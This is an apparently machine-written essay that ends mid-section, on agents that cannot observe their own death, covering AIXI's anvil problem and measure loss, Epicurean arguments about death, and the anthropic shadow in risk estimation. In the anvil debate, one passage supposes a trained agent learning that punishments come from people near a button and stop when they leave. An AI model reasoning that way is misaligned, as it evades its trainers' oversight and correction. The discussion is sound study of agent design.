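# Agents that never observe their own death: Epicurus, survivorship bias and quantum immortality

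## Why an agent's own destruction is missing from its data

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and uses it to choose actions. People, chess programs and robots are all agents. No agent ever observes its own death, because a person makes no observations after dying and a robot records nothing after its processor burns out. Philosophers, statisticians and physicists have based arguments on this gap about whether death is bad, how dangerous the world is, and whether anyone should expect to die at all. The gap also matters to engineers, because a machine that learns only from its own past has no examples of mistakes that destroy it.

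The standard illustration is the anvil problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, raised against AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI and a simplified version of it would sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves, "just to see what happens". For example, AIXI might run on a laboratory computer with a camera and a robot arm. It has dropped cups, books and bricks, and received another picture from the camera after each drop, but it has never dropped an anvil on the case that holds its own processor. Under some of the explanations that fit everything it has seen, dropping the anvil leads to a large reward, and it is normally sensible for a learner to test such an explanation. AIXI has no record of its own destruction, so it has no data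 that would distinguish this experiment from the earlier ones.

### Percepts, histories and AIXI

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a cycle. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward (a number). The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and the agent is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action. Death here means that the environment returns no percept, which can happen to an agent that has no body and feels no pain. The rule accepts only histories that end in a percept, so the agent takes no further action and the cycle stops.

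A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Here, it is the probability of a particular next percept given the history and the action just taken. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5.

AIXI is a theoretical model of how a learner with unlimited computing power would behave. Nobody could build it, since no computer can carry out the calculation. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and produce percepts as output. Before any data arrive, it gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. As percepts arrive, it shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them, then takes the action with the highest expected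 reward under the new weights.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons, and has no reason to think that the game is computing the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) similarly contrasts Alexei, who plays a game from outside it, with Emmy, who lives inside her environment and is made of the same pieces as everything else there. AIXI is a model of Alexei, but a real machine is in Emmy's position, and if it reasons like Alexei, it can drop the anvil on itself.

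An agent of this kind can still represent its own end, in a roundabout way. Suppose a hypothesis assigns probabilities to all the possible next percepts and they add up to only 0.9. The missing 0.1 can stand for the chance that no percept comes. Martin and colleagues call this shortfall the measure loss:

measure loss = 1 − (the sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts, given the history and the action)

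They interpret it as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. The agent needs no symbol for death and no concept of it.

### Unobservable does not mean unpredictable

No living person has experienced death either, yet most people keep away from cliff edges. Rob Bensinger (2014) based his criticism in *The Problem with AIXI* on this difference between people and AIXI. In his mock dialogue between Xia, who defends AIXI, and a critic called Rob B., the critic argues that people see others die, suffer brain damage and take drugs, and from this draw conclusions about a whole class of minds that includes their own. On this view, AIXI can learn everything about how other bodies break without ever applying it to itself.

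Matheist, a commenter under Bensinger's post, suggested how AIXI might generalise in the same way. Two identical AIXI-type agents would use cameras and mirrors to watch their own arms move, and would then be put in a room together, where each might come to recognise the other as a thing like itself. Another commenter, cromulented, objected that this would not teach either agent about death, because if an anvil crushed one, the survivor would keep receiving percepts, and the crushing would be a percept of the same kind as any other. Matheist then strengthened the proposal by letting the agents read each other's observations and rewards directly. After an anvil lands on one of them, the rest read garbage from its feed. An agent that has already worked out that the same sort of machinery produces its own feed now has a reason to avoid anvils.

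Another obstacle is that AIXI cannot hold a complete model of its twin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so its set of hypotheses excludes any world that contains a second AIXI. Guarantees that assume the true world is in that set then no longer apply. The commenter V_V thought this might not be severe, because AIXI could still consider computable approximations of itself.

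The twin objection is right about the data, but it proves less than it seems to. A funeral is also one more percept to the mourner. It becomes a warning only if the mourner also believes they are the same kind of thing as the person in the coffin, and no single observation supplies that belief. So the disagreement is about which hypotheses an agent starts with and how much weight it gives them.

Bensinger's critic has a more technical argument, which applies even if AIXI's hypotheses include programs that halt. A program that reproduces the history so far and then halts needs an extra instruction, so there is always a shorter program that reproduces the same history and carries on. AIXI favours short programs, so it will favour the one that carries on. The commenter Cyan suspected that the halting program is actually shorter, because a program that gets the physics of anvils and circuits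 right but exempts one particular computer needs extra code for the exemption. Another commenter, itaibn0, replied that every hypothesis to which AIXI gives significant weight already singles out that computer, since a hypothesis gets its weight by reproducing what that computer receives. The answer depends on the program lengths, which neither commenter calculated.

The strongest version of the complaint, that AIXI rules out its own death altogether, looks wrong for AIXI as its theorists now define it. Cole Wyeth pointed out in a later comment under the same post that some programs loop forever without producing another output, so the standard AIXI does consider histories that stop. In his view this could even be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases. A narrower complaint survives. Take two hypotheses that differ only in that one of them carries a risk of termination. No percept can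 ever favour the risky one. Only the agent's death could do that, as Martin and colleagues observe, and the agent cannot learn from it. (What follows for AIXI's beliefs in the long run is a matter of theorems, which come later.)

Several people doubted that these problems are specific to AIXI. Cyan remarked that small children make the same kind of mistake, and that only their parents' precautions keep them from being maimed. A commenter on the post *Failures of an embodied AIXI* discussed an AIXI-like agent that could rewrite its own program and would probably wreck itself. The commenter called this a problem for every agent that starts without detailed information about its environment. Another comment there says that a simulation that continues past the agent's destruction is no more mysterious than a person's forecast of the world after their own death.

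Bensinger accepted the point about children, but argued that a newborn drops things on itself because it has seen very little, whereas AIXI's starting assumptions are skewed, so more data may not help. He said his criticism fails if AIXI begins without a conception of death but eventually arrives at one. According to Wyeth, Hutter expects the problem not to matter in practice, because an agent that watches its own hand write on paper will build up a model of most of its hardware.

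Xia suggests that trainers could fill the gap by slightly reducing AIXI's reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Rob B finds three faults in this. First, the agent learns what its trainers think is deadly, which may differ from what is deadly. Second, it may still assign some probability to a large reward at the bottom of a cliff, and accept a small punishment to find out. Third, it will learn that the punishments come from people near a button and that they stop when those people leave. These faults don't depend on infinite computing power, so a learner with limited computing power could share them.

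Partial damage is a more promising source of evidence. Itaibn0 imagined AIXI spread over several machines in different cities. When one machine goes down, the agent can no longer observe or act in that city, and it can record this because the other machines are still running. Predicting the effect of losing all the machines then takes a fairly ordinary extrapolation. The commenter lmm asked why the agent would mind losing a city, and itaibn0 replied that it has no reason to mind if the loss doesn't harm its goals. That may well be right, but it concerns what the agent values, while the anvil problem was originally about what the agent can predict.

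### Three questions

Participants in the anvil debate repeatedly conflate these matters. Considering each one separately helps when evaluating any argument about death or any design for an agent.

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, since nobody is there to experience it. A designer who leaves termination out of an agent's rewards has also assigned a value to the agent's ending, perhaps without noticing.

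Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who survived a selection process as typical of all who entered it. Its extreme case is the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes that no observer could find in their own history because they would have left no observers.

Believers in quantum immortality think an agent's forecast should leave out the futures in which the agent no longer exists. They start from the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs in some branch of reality, and conclude that an agent should always expect to be in a branch where it is alive.

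A person can get any one of these wrong and the others right. A soldier may know the exact odds of dying and not care. Someone who has driven home drunk for years may care a great deal about dying but take their survival as proof of skill. Someone else might care, know the odds, and still play Russian roulette for money, reasoning that they will only remember games they won.

### Learning from observations and conditioning on survival

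The drunk driver and the roulette player both end up expecting to live, so the difference between them is easy to miss, but a small calculation makes it clear.

A robot can pull a lever or leave it alone. The lever is either harmless or faulty, and each pull of a faulty lever has a 50% chance of destroying the robot. The robot initially assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. It earns 10 points for a pull it survives, 8 for leaving the lever alone, and 0 if it is destroyed.

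The first case is an observation-conditioned agent, whose beliefs rest only on its own history. Before any pull, it assigns a 1/2 chance that the lever is faulty and a 1/2 chance that a faulty lever will end it, so its chance of ending is 1/4. Pulling has an expected value of 7.5, so it leaves the lever alone. Suppose an engineer then forces it to pull once, and it receives a percept. That percept was certain if the lever was harmless and had a 1/2 chance if it was faulty, so the probability of a fault drops to 1/3 and the chance of ending on the next pull to 1/6. Survival alone has raised the expected value of pulling to about 8.3, and the robot will now pull unprompted. It still assigns a probability to its own end, which shrinks with each pull it survives but doesn't reach zero.

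Suppose the same robot also conditions on survival. It drops the outcomes in which it is destroyed and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. It then expects 10 points from the first pull and chooses to make that pull.

| Pulls survived | Probability that the lever is faulty | Chance of ending on the next pull | The same chance after conditioning on survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
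| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 0 |

In the mathematics of AIXI, the rescaling step is called Solomonoff normalisation. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. This removes the measure loss, so Martin and colleagues class the rescaled version of any environment as safe, however deadly the original. What an agent learns from surviving also depends on when it rescales. The robot in the table compares its two hypotheses before rescaling, so it still learns something from having survived. If it rescaled within each hypothesis before comparing them, both would give survival a probability of 1, and the probability of a fault would stay at 1/2 no matter how many pulls the robot survived.

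An agent can learn only from its own percepts. Conditioning on survival is an extra step, and the fact that nobody observes their own death does not by itself justify it. An engineer can correct the first robot, but not the second, by showing it the lever's wiring. If the wiring proves the fault beyond doubt, the first robot puts its chance of ending at 1/2, values a pull at 5 points and does not pull. The second robot can agree that the lever is faulty and still expect 10 points, because it counts only the outcomes in which it survives.

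## Whether death costs nothing because it is never experienced

The oldest of the three questions is what an ending is worth. Epicurus (341–270 BC) answered that death is nothing to us. He was a hedonist, which means he thought that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. By pleasure he mostly meant freedom from bodily pain and mental distress. The fear of death causes a good deal of mental distress, and Epicurus believed that a sound argument could remove that fear.

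Epicurus, in *Letter to Menoeceus*, gives two arguments within a few lines of each other. One is about sensation:

1. Everything good or bad for a person consists in sensation.
2. Death is the end of all sensation.
3. So death is nothing to us.

Epicurus's *Principal Doctrines*, a list of forty short maxims, contains the same argument in a single sentence. The other argument in the letter is about existence:

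1. As long as a person exists, their death has not come.
2. Once their death has come, they no longer exist.
3. So death is nothing to the living and nothing to the dead.

Both arguments assume that there is no afterlife. Epicurus thought that the study of nature shows this, and most of the philosophers who have answered him grant it. His Roman follower Lucretius supports the argument about existence in *De Rerum Natura*, a long poem on Epicurean physics. He argues that a man can suffer a misfortune only if he exists when it happens, and that death ends his existence.

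Voorhoeve (2018) explains in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death* that the premises of the argument about sensation establish only that death is not bad in itself. A hedonist can accept them and still think death bad by comparison, because a person who dies misses pleasures they would have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, revised July 2026) fills this gap with the extra premise that something is bad for a person through its effects only if it makes them have something that is bad in itself. For example, watching a stranger break an arm is bad for the onlooker in this way because it makes the onlooker sad. Being dead doesn't make the dead person feel sad or anything else. The extra premise makes the argument valid, and much of the modern debate is about whether to accept the premise.

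### Dying, being dead and the prospect of death

Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, the best-known modern defence of Epicurus, distinguishes dying, the process that leads to death, from being dead, the condition that follows. He reserves "death" for the moment between them, which may have no duration. Epicurus's conclusion is plausible only about being dead, because dying happens to a living person and can be very painful. Epicurus offered the separate consolation that extreme pain is always brief, but anyone who has nursed a cancer patient may doubt it.

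The prospect of death can also hurt. Epicurus thought this pain groundless, because something that causes no trouble when it arrives gives no reason for distress beforehand. Rosenbaum compares this distress with waiting for a root canal. A person who dreads being dead experiences only the dread, whereas the dental patient also experiences the drilling.

Lucretius thought people dread death because they imagine they will still be there to feel it. A man who pictures vultures tearing at his corpse imagines, without realizing it, that he is standing beside the body, and he attributes his own feelings to it. This seems right about some fears, such as the fear of burial. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, the essay that began the modern debate, doubts that it explains the fear of death in general. He points out that total unconsciousness is just as impossible to imagine from the inside, yet people don't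 usually mind being unconscious, provided they wake up and lose little of their waking life. Apparently they mind death because of the life they lose.

### Whether a harm has to be felt

If good and bad consist in sensation, then what people don't know can't hurt them. Nagel finds this hard to believe. If a man's friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but stay polite to his face, most people would say that something bad has happened to him, even if he never finds out. In a later version of the essay, Nagel adds that people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad, not the other way around.

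Rosenbaum's answer is to weaken the premise. He drops the requirement that a person actually feel the harm and asks only that they be able to experience it:

1. A state of affairs is bad for a person only if they can experience it at some time.
2. A person can experience a state of affairs only if it begins before they die.
3. A person's being dead does not begin before they die.
4. So being dead is not bad for the person.

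Rosenbaum uses "experience" to mean at least that something affects a person, even if the person doesn't notice it, as with a low dose of radiation. The man with false friends is not a counterexample, because he could find out about them. To support the weakened premise, Rosenbaum imagines a permanently deaf person at a dreadful performance of a Mozart symphony. He says the performance can't be bad for this person, because they can't hear it.

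Rosenbaum's example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the deaf person in it avoids something bad, whereas the dispute about death is over whether missing something good can count as a harm. If the orchestra plays superbly, the deaf listener can't experience that either, and it is natural to say that deafness is bad for them because they miss such performances.

Taylor Cyr's *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?* describes an attempt by the philosopher John Martin Fischer to show that something can be bad for a person who could never experience it. In Fischer's version of the betrayal, the false friends employ a man called White, who can stop any news of it from reaching the victim. The victim now cannot discover the betrayal, in the relevant sense, yet it seems no less bad. An Epicurean can reply that the victim at least exists and is capable of experience, while a dead person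 is not. That reply relies on the argument about existence as well as the argument about sensation.

Nagel's most discussed example is closer to death. A brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the mental condition of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining desires. The man doesn't mind, but Nagel thinks he has still suffered a catastrophe, and that the victim is the adult he used to be. According to Cyr, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that the example gets part of its force from the fact that the damaged man is still there to pity. The example also assumes that pleasure is not the only good. If it were, and the custodian did the job well, the man's life might contain as much good as before, so anyone who sees a catastrophe here has to count something besides pleasure as a good, which Epicurus would not do.

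Some philosophers think that how well a person's life goes depends on whether their desires come true. Suppose a mother wants her daughter to be happy, and the daughter is happy on the other side of the world, but the mother never hears of it. On this view the mother's life still goes better, so death can harm people by thwarting their desires even though they never learn of the failure.

A simpler objection, also from Nagel, requires no assumption beyond hedonism. An anaesthetic is good for a patient because it prevents pain during the operation, not because it gives pleasure, and it would have been good even if the patient had died without waking. Similarly, an anaesthetic that makes someone sleep through their own wedding is bad for them because it prevents them from enjoying it. So something can be good or bad for a person because of the experiences it prevents, which the premise borrowed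 from the Stanford Encyclopedia rules out. I think this objection is more damaging than the stories about betrayal, because an Epicurean can't answer it by denying that unfelt harms exist.

### A life that ends at 40 and the same life ending at 80

Nagel holds that death is bad because of the good life it takes away. Philosophers call this the deprivation account, and its other defenders include Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley. They usually make it precise by comparing whole lives. A person's lifetime welfare is the good in their life minus the bad. An event is bad for them overall if it makes their lifetime welfare lower than it would otherwise have been, and good if it makes it higher.

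Suppose Clara dies painlessly in her sleep at 40. Each good year of her life counts for 2 points and each bad year for −1. If she had lived, she might have had thirty more good years and then ten bad ones, or an illness that made all forty years bad.

| Clara's life | Up to 40 | From 40 to 80 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies at 40 | 80 | – | 80 |
| Lives to 80, mostly well | 80 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 130 |
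| Lives to 80 in constant illness | 80 | −40 | 40 |

Dying at 40 left Clara 50 points worse off if the alternative was a mostly good life, but 40 points better off if the alternative was constant illness. If a hidden heart defect would have killed her at 41 after one more good year, dying at 40 left her only 2 points worse off. The calculation doesn't require her to feel the loss, and a hedonist can use it by counting only pleasures and pains.

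Nagel goes further than the table. He thinks experience has positive value in itself, beyond whatever is pleasant or painful in it, so life is worth having even when the bad outweighs the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people gladly accept unconsciousness to escape the pain of surgery. The deprivation account doesn't depend on Nagel's stronger view.

Rosenbaum objects that death is a strange kind of loss. When creditors take a shopkeeper's business, the shopkeeper still exists afterwards to be without it, but Clara no longer exists to be without the forty years she loses. He concludes that defenders of the deprivation account need to give a special reason for treating death like ordinary losses that are bad for people. They can answer that the table compares two possible lives and includes nothing about Clara's condition after death.

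Another difficulty is that the account implies harm in too many cases. Suppose a stranger decides to give you a winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before handing it over. Your life goes much worse than it would have, yet it sounds odd to say that the stroke harmed you. Draper (1999), in *Disappointment, Sadness, and Death*, accepts that death deprives people of benefits but denies that every deprivation deserves distress. He regards a typical premature death as a terrible misfortune but finds little reason to be troubled about dying at an advanced age. Nagel was less sure about old age. Most people think Keats's death at 25 was tragic and Tolstoy's at 82 was not, but Nagel remarks that death at 80 would be a tragedy if people normally lived for a thousand years.

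### When the harm happens

If dying at 40 was bad for Clara, an Epicurean can ask when it was bad for her. A person who catches flu is worse off later, during the illness, but Clara no longer exists after she dies.

George Pitcher answers that she was worse off while she was alive. If she wanted to see her pupils grow up but was going to die first, her desire was already going to fail, whether or not she knew it. This answer works only if a thwarted desire can be bad for someone who doesn't feel thwarted. Julian Lamont says the harm occurs when something ensures that she will miss the goods in question, which may be at the moment of death. But someone who catches a virus that ensures a week in bed is not worse off at the moment of infection.

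Bradley and Neil Feit place the harm after death, in the years Clara would have been enjoying. This fits the flu, but it requires saying how well off she is in those years. The obvious suggestion is that her welfare is zero, which is lower than 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that only something capable of faring well or badly can have a welfare of zero. A living person could have zero welfare during an hour in which nothing good or bad happens to them, but a corpse, like a shoe, has no welfare level at all.

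Nagel denies that the misfortune of death has an exact place in time. He observes that Bach had more life than Schubert, but nobody thinks that Shakespeare has so far had more of the evil of death than Proust, although he has been dead longer. Feldman treats the badness of a death as a timeless fact, like the fact that 6 is less than 7. A footnote in the later version of Nagel's essay gives a simpler example. Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV, but there is no good answer to when he was taller.

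This last approach, which Jens Johansson named atemporalism, seems to have the fewest drawbacks. It gives up the assumption that whatever is bad for a person must make them worse off at some particular time. That assumption is harmless for a toothache, but it is hard to see what would justify it when comparing lifetime totals of 80 and 130, since a person doesn't have a lifetime total at any particular time.

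### The time before birth

Lucretius asked his readers to look back at the ages before they were born. They had felt nothing when Carthage and Rome fought a war that shook the whole world. He wrote that nature shows us that time as a mirror of the time after death, and that there is nothing dreadful in it.

This is a convincing argument that being dead is not painful, and Nagel would agree. It is more troubling as an objection to the deprivation account. If Clara loses good years by dying at 40 instead of 80, then she also seems to lose good years by being born in 1980 instead of 1940, yet hardly anyone grieves over being born late.

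Nagel's first reply was that Clara could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born in 1940 would have been someone else. Rosenbaum answered that if the time of birth is essential to who a person is, the time of death should be too. This seems hasty, because people constantly consider what would happen to the same person if they lived longer. Nagel had already explained that one person's life could continue in different ways from the same beginning, but that lives with different beginnings would belong to different people.

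A better objection is that a person might have been born earlier. Fischer imagines a fertilised egg that spends years in a freezer. If someone had thawed it sooner, the same individual would apparently have been born sooner. Nagel came to doubt his own reply because of a similar fantasy by Robert Nozick, in which people hatch from spores that have existed for ages. A person in that world could regret hatching late, but Nagel thought the regret would feel different from the fear of death. He concluded in a footnote that Lucretius's argument was still unanswered.

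Frederik Kaufman tried to defend the reply by changing what counts as the person. If "Clara" means the woman with these particular memories, attachments and character, an earlier birth would have produced someone with different ones, while a later death would only have added to hers. Cyr is sceptical because a poor education can be bad for a child even if a good one would have given the child a very different character. People therefore seem to care about more than the character they ended up with.

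Feldman, by contrast, accepted the symmetry. To treat early death and late birth alike, he would rather start regarding late birth as bad than stop regarding early death as bad.

Anthony Brueckner and Fischer defended the ordinary attitude with a thought experiment. You wake up in a hospital that is testing a drug that gives patients an hour of intense pleasure and then makes them forget it. The nurse isn't sure whether you had your hour yesterday or will have it tomorrow. Nearly everyone would hope for tomorrow. On their view, people care about the future goods that death takes away but are indifferent to the past goods that late birth takes away. Feldman argued that their principle has several possible readings and that none of them solves Lucretius's problem. They replied that they should have referred to what it is rational to prefer, rather than what people happen to prefer, but a follower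 of Lucretius will still ask why the preference is rational. One answer suggested in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that people have projects, which they can't continue into the past.

None of these replies has won general agreement. But even if Lucretius's argument succeeded, it would show only that early death and late birth are equally bad. He would still need Epicurus's premises, or something like them, to show that neither is bad at all.

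### Whether an Epicurean has reason to go on living

Epicurus held that a wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end. He did not conclude from his view of death that an Epicurean has no reason to look before crossing a road. He scorned people who say that it is best never to have been born and second best to die quickly, and asked why they are still here if they believe it.

An Epicurean would avoid being hit by a cart partly because it hurts. It is harder to explain why an Epicurean would avoid a painless death like Clara's. Epicurus said that a wise person wants the most pleasant time and not merely the longest, just as a sensible diner prefers the most pleasant meal to the largest. Bernard Williams, a twentieth-century English philosopher, objected that if the rewards of life are worth having, more of them must be better than fewer, so a long life full of them must be better than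 one cut off before they arrive.

Epicurus's answer depends on his unusual theory of pleasure. He held that once pain and distress are gone, pleasure can vary but not increase. Someone who understands this has a complete life and does not need unlimited time. The *Principal Doctrines* state that limited and unlimited time contain equal pleasure when measured by reason. Such a person still "does not shun pleasure" and will gladly accept another good day if one comes.

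Voorhoeve defends Epicurus while accepting the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person whenever more time would have made their life as a whole better. He argues that more time would not improve an Epicurean sage's life as a whole, because the sage has trained away the desires that death could defeat. The sage's remaining desires are mostly conditional, such as the desire to spend next year among friends if still alive then. A sage can also care about what happens after death, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the sage's survival. Epicurus, for example, cared about the Garden and arranged in his will for sympathetic Athenian citizens to inherit its land. On this reading a sage loses nothing by dying, although other people may lose a great deal.

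The distinction between kinds of desire comes from Williams, who used it against the Epicureans. A woman who wants to die may still want food and warm clothes for as long as she has to live, but those desires give her no reason to stay alive. A father who wants his daughter to have a good start in life does have a reason, because he can help her only if he survives. Williams called desires like his categorical, since they don't depend on the assumption that one will be alive. An early death is a misfortune because it prevents people from fulfilling them.

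An Epicurean could try to get rid of categorical desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone who wants nothing that death could defeat avoids one sort of loss but also gives up whatever they would have gained from having and fulfilling such desires. Giving these up may be as bad as the harm it prevents. Voorhoeve's sage avoids this objection only if tranquillity is as good as Epicurus thought, and a parent with young children may reasonably doubt that.

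Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires and become so bored that never dying would be intolerable. Lucretius has Nature make a similar point when she tells a complaining mortal that she has no new pleasures to invent, and that everything would stay the same even if he lived for ever. Nagel and Fischer both deny that a very long life must become tedious. A person can acquire new interests gradually, and few people regard that as a kind of death. Even if Williams is right, boredom after several centuries gives Clara no reason to be indifferent to dying at 40.

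### Three claims about the value of death

"Death is nothing to us" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The most literal reading is that death has no value for the dead. In the Greek, death is nothing *pros hēmas*, "in relation to us". Once Clara has died, there is nobody for whom anything could go well or badly, so the table has a dash for her welfare after 40. The dash marks a missing value, which differs from zero just as a broken thermometer differs from one that reads zero degrees.

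Assigning death a value of zero, instead of leaving its value blank, places it on the same scale as life, above every bad future and below every good one. With a zero in place of the dash, Clara's total is still 80, and a future worth 50 is still better than no future. So someone who values death at zero has a strong reason to avoid it whenever the rest of their life looks good, and a reason to welcome it when the rest looks bad enough.

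The claim that death is no worse than living on is a comparison, and it doesn't follow from either of the others. It would be true of Clara if her remaining years were worth nothing or less, or if her life were already complete in Epicurus's sense, so that further good years would add nothing. In the second case, the claim depends on his theory of pleasure and not on the fact that she won't experience being dead.

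Even when a death's value isn't zero, that value doesn't determine how the death ranks among the alternatives. *Good to die*, which works within an Epicurean framework and rejects Feldman's argument, holds that death is almost always good for the person who dies but often less good for them than not dying. Whether or not this view is right, it is consistent, because a good outcome can still be worse than an alternative, as a prize of 10 is worse than a prize of 50.

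Epicurus also never suggested that death is improbable. He told Menoeceus neither to count on the future nor to despair of it. Lucretius wrote that everyone has a fixed end to meet, and that a longer life takes nothing away from the time spent dead. Their readers would have known the risk of dying. Voorhoeve cites historians' estimates that a 20-year-old in the ancient world had an 8% chance of dying within five years and could expect to live about 28 more. Voorhoeve's sage needs true beliefs about such risks, because the training is meant to produce calm without self-deception. An Epicurean about to board a leaky ship should therefore estimate the same chance of drowning as any other passenger would.

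## What past survival shows about danger

Every ship in a harbour, even a rotten one, has survived all its past crossings, because the ships that sank are no longer there to board. A record of forty safe crossings can therefore give a passenger too much confidence in a leaky ship.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this survivorship bias with David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because no living centenarian has had a fatal heart attack on any diet, and he would probably have found centenarians on the Mediterranean diet even if it were bad for the heart.

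Now suppose David picked the ten people at random when they were young, and all ten reached 100. That would be good evidence for the diet. The ten old people could be the same in both studies, but in the second, an early death would have shown up in his results.

Thomas shows with another example that evidence can be informative even when it could not have come out differently. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only big fish. Normally this is no evidence about small fish, because they would have slipped through. But if Sarah knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she could not have caught one in either case. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, including how she came to have that net.

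### The model behind the anthropic shadow

Humanity's past is harder to classify than David's two studies. Although researchers didn't choose to study humanity because it had survived, no human would have existed to find the evidence if life on Earth had ended a million years ago.

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that survivorship bias leads scientists to underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters. Geologists estimate how often giant volcanoes erupt by counting the traces of past eruptions, but if an eruption had ended the human line, no geologists would exist to count it. The paper calls this gap in the observable record the anthropic shadow.

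Their simplest model covers one interval of the past. A catastrophe happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity's ancestors survive it with probability Q. If it doesn't happen, they survive for certain. So people can be here today in two ways: either there was no catastrophe, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and their ancestors survived it, which has probability PQ. Given that people are here, the probability that a catastrophe happened is:

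PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago, with P at 0.5 per million years and Q at 0.1. Out of 200 planets like Earth, 100 would have such an eruption within a million years, and people would survive on 10 of those. Adding the 100 planets without an eruption gives 110 inhabited planets. On 10 of them, or 1/11, the inhabitants could find evidence of an eruption in the rocks. The formula gives the same fraction. The true chance of an eruption is 1/2, which is 5.5 times as large.

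Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, which Ćirković had already used with the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). The ratio grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier. It is 50.5 when Q is 0.01, and it increases without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

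Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument. Life on Earth has lasted nearly 4 billion years, but they say this gives a false sense of security, because observers can only find themselves in places that have escaped destruction. In their view, our survival does not seem to rule out that a typical region of space is sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky.

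This matters for the safety of particle colliders. Physicists have considered whether a collider could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that there was little to fear because cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without causing a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody would survive vacuum decay, so the survival of the Earth and the Moon should not reassure us.

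A plot of the known impact craters by size and age shows no large, recent ones. This is weak evidence for an anthropic shadow. Large impacts are rare and the recent past is short, so there would probably be none even without a shadow.

### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas accepts the figure of 1/11 but thinks it does not support the conclusion. His own example, Supervolcano, extends the model over many generations. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation and knows Q but not P. He learns from the rocks that eruptions came before a certain fraction of the generations so far, and that life survived every eruption. Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time to argue that, after enough generations, Jack should be confident that P is close to that fraction.

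Jacob flips a coin that may be biased many times and gets heads 40% of the time. Nobody disputes that he can then be confident that the chance of heads is about 0.4.

Next, Jacob's dog Gemma watches the flips. Each time the coin lands heads there is a known chance that she barks, but she happens to stay quiet throughout. Jacob has already counted the heads, so her silence gives him no more information about the coin's bias. Suppose there were eight heads, and Gemma stays quiet at any one of them with probability q. The chance that she stays quiet at all eight is q⁸, whatever the bias of the coin, so his estimate should stay at 0.4. If he had not been watching the coin, her silence would have been evidence that there were few heads.

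In the volcanic version of this case, eruptions take the place of heads and fatal eruptions take the place of barks. Jill, a Martian of Jack's generation, studies the Earth from a planet where life is in no danger. She learns how often eruptions have happened and that none was fatal. She would have been there to find out if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so no part of Earth's history is in an anthropic shadow for her. According to Thomas, she should reason as Jacob does.

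The last step extends Jill's estimate to Jack. They can share almost everything they know, including Earth's history, the value of Q and the fact that they both exist. The only relevant difference left is that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why being Jack or being Jill should be more likely under one value of P than another, so Jack's estimate should be the same as Jill's. Jack, unlike Jill, could have inferred without looking that no eruption had been fatal, because he is a late Earthling. Thomas argues that this doesn't change the estimate, because Jack also had to learn that he is a late Earthling, and for all he could have known beforehand, he might have been a Martian.

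Toby Crisford had reached the same view earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, using the example of a planet where catastrophes sometimes turn the sky green instead of killing anyone. He also described a game in which a player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other only once. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either the same gun or the other one. If survival is no evidence about which gun it was, the player has no reason to keep it rather than swap. But an outsider taking bets would see that players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who swap survive about once in 1,000 games, because they must face the dangerous gun in one of the two rounds.

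### Why Jack should not multiply by 5.5

If P is known to be 1/2, survivors have a 1/11 chance of finding that an eruption occurred in a given period. This doesn't answer Jack's question, because he knows how many eruptions there were and wants to know P.

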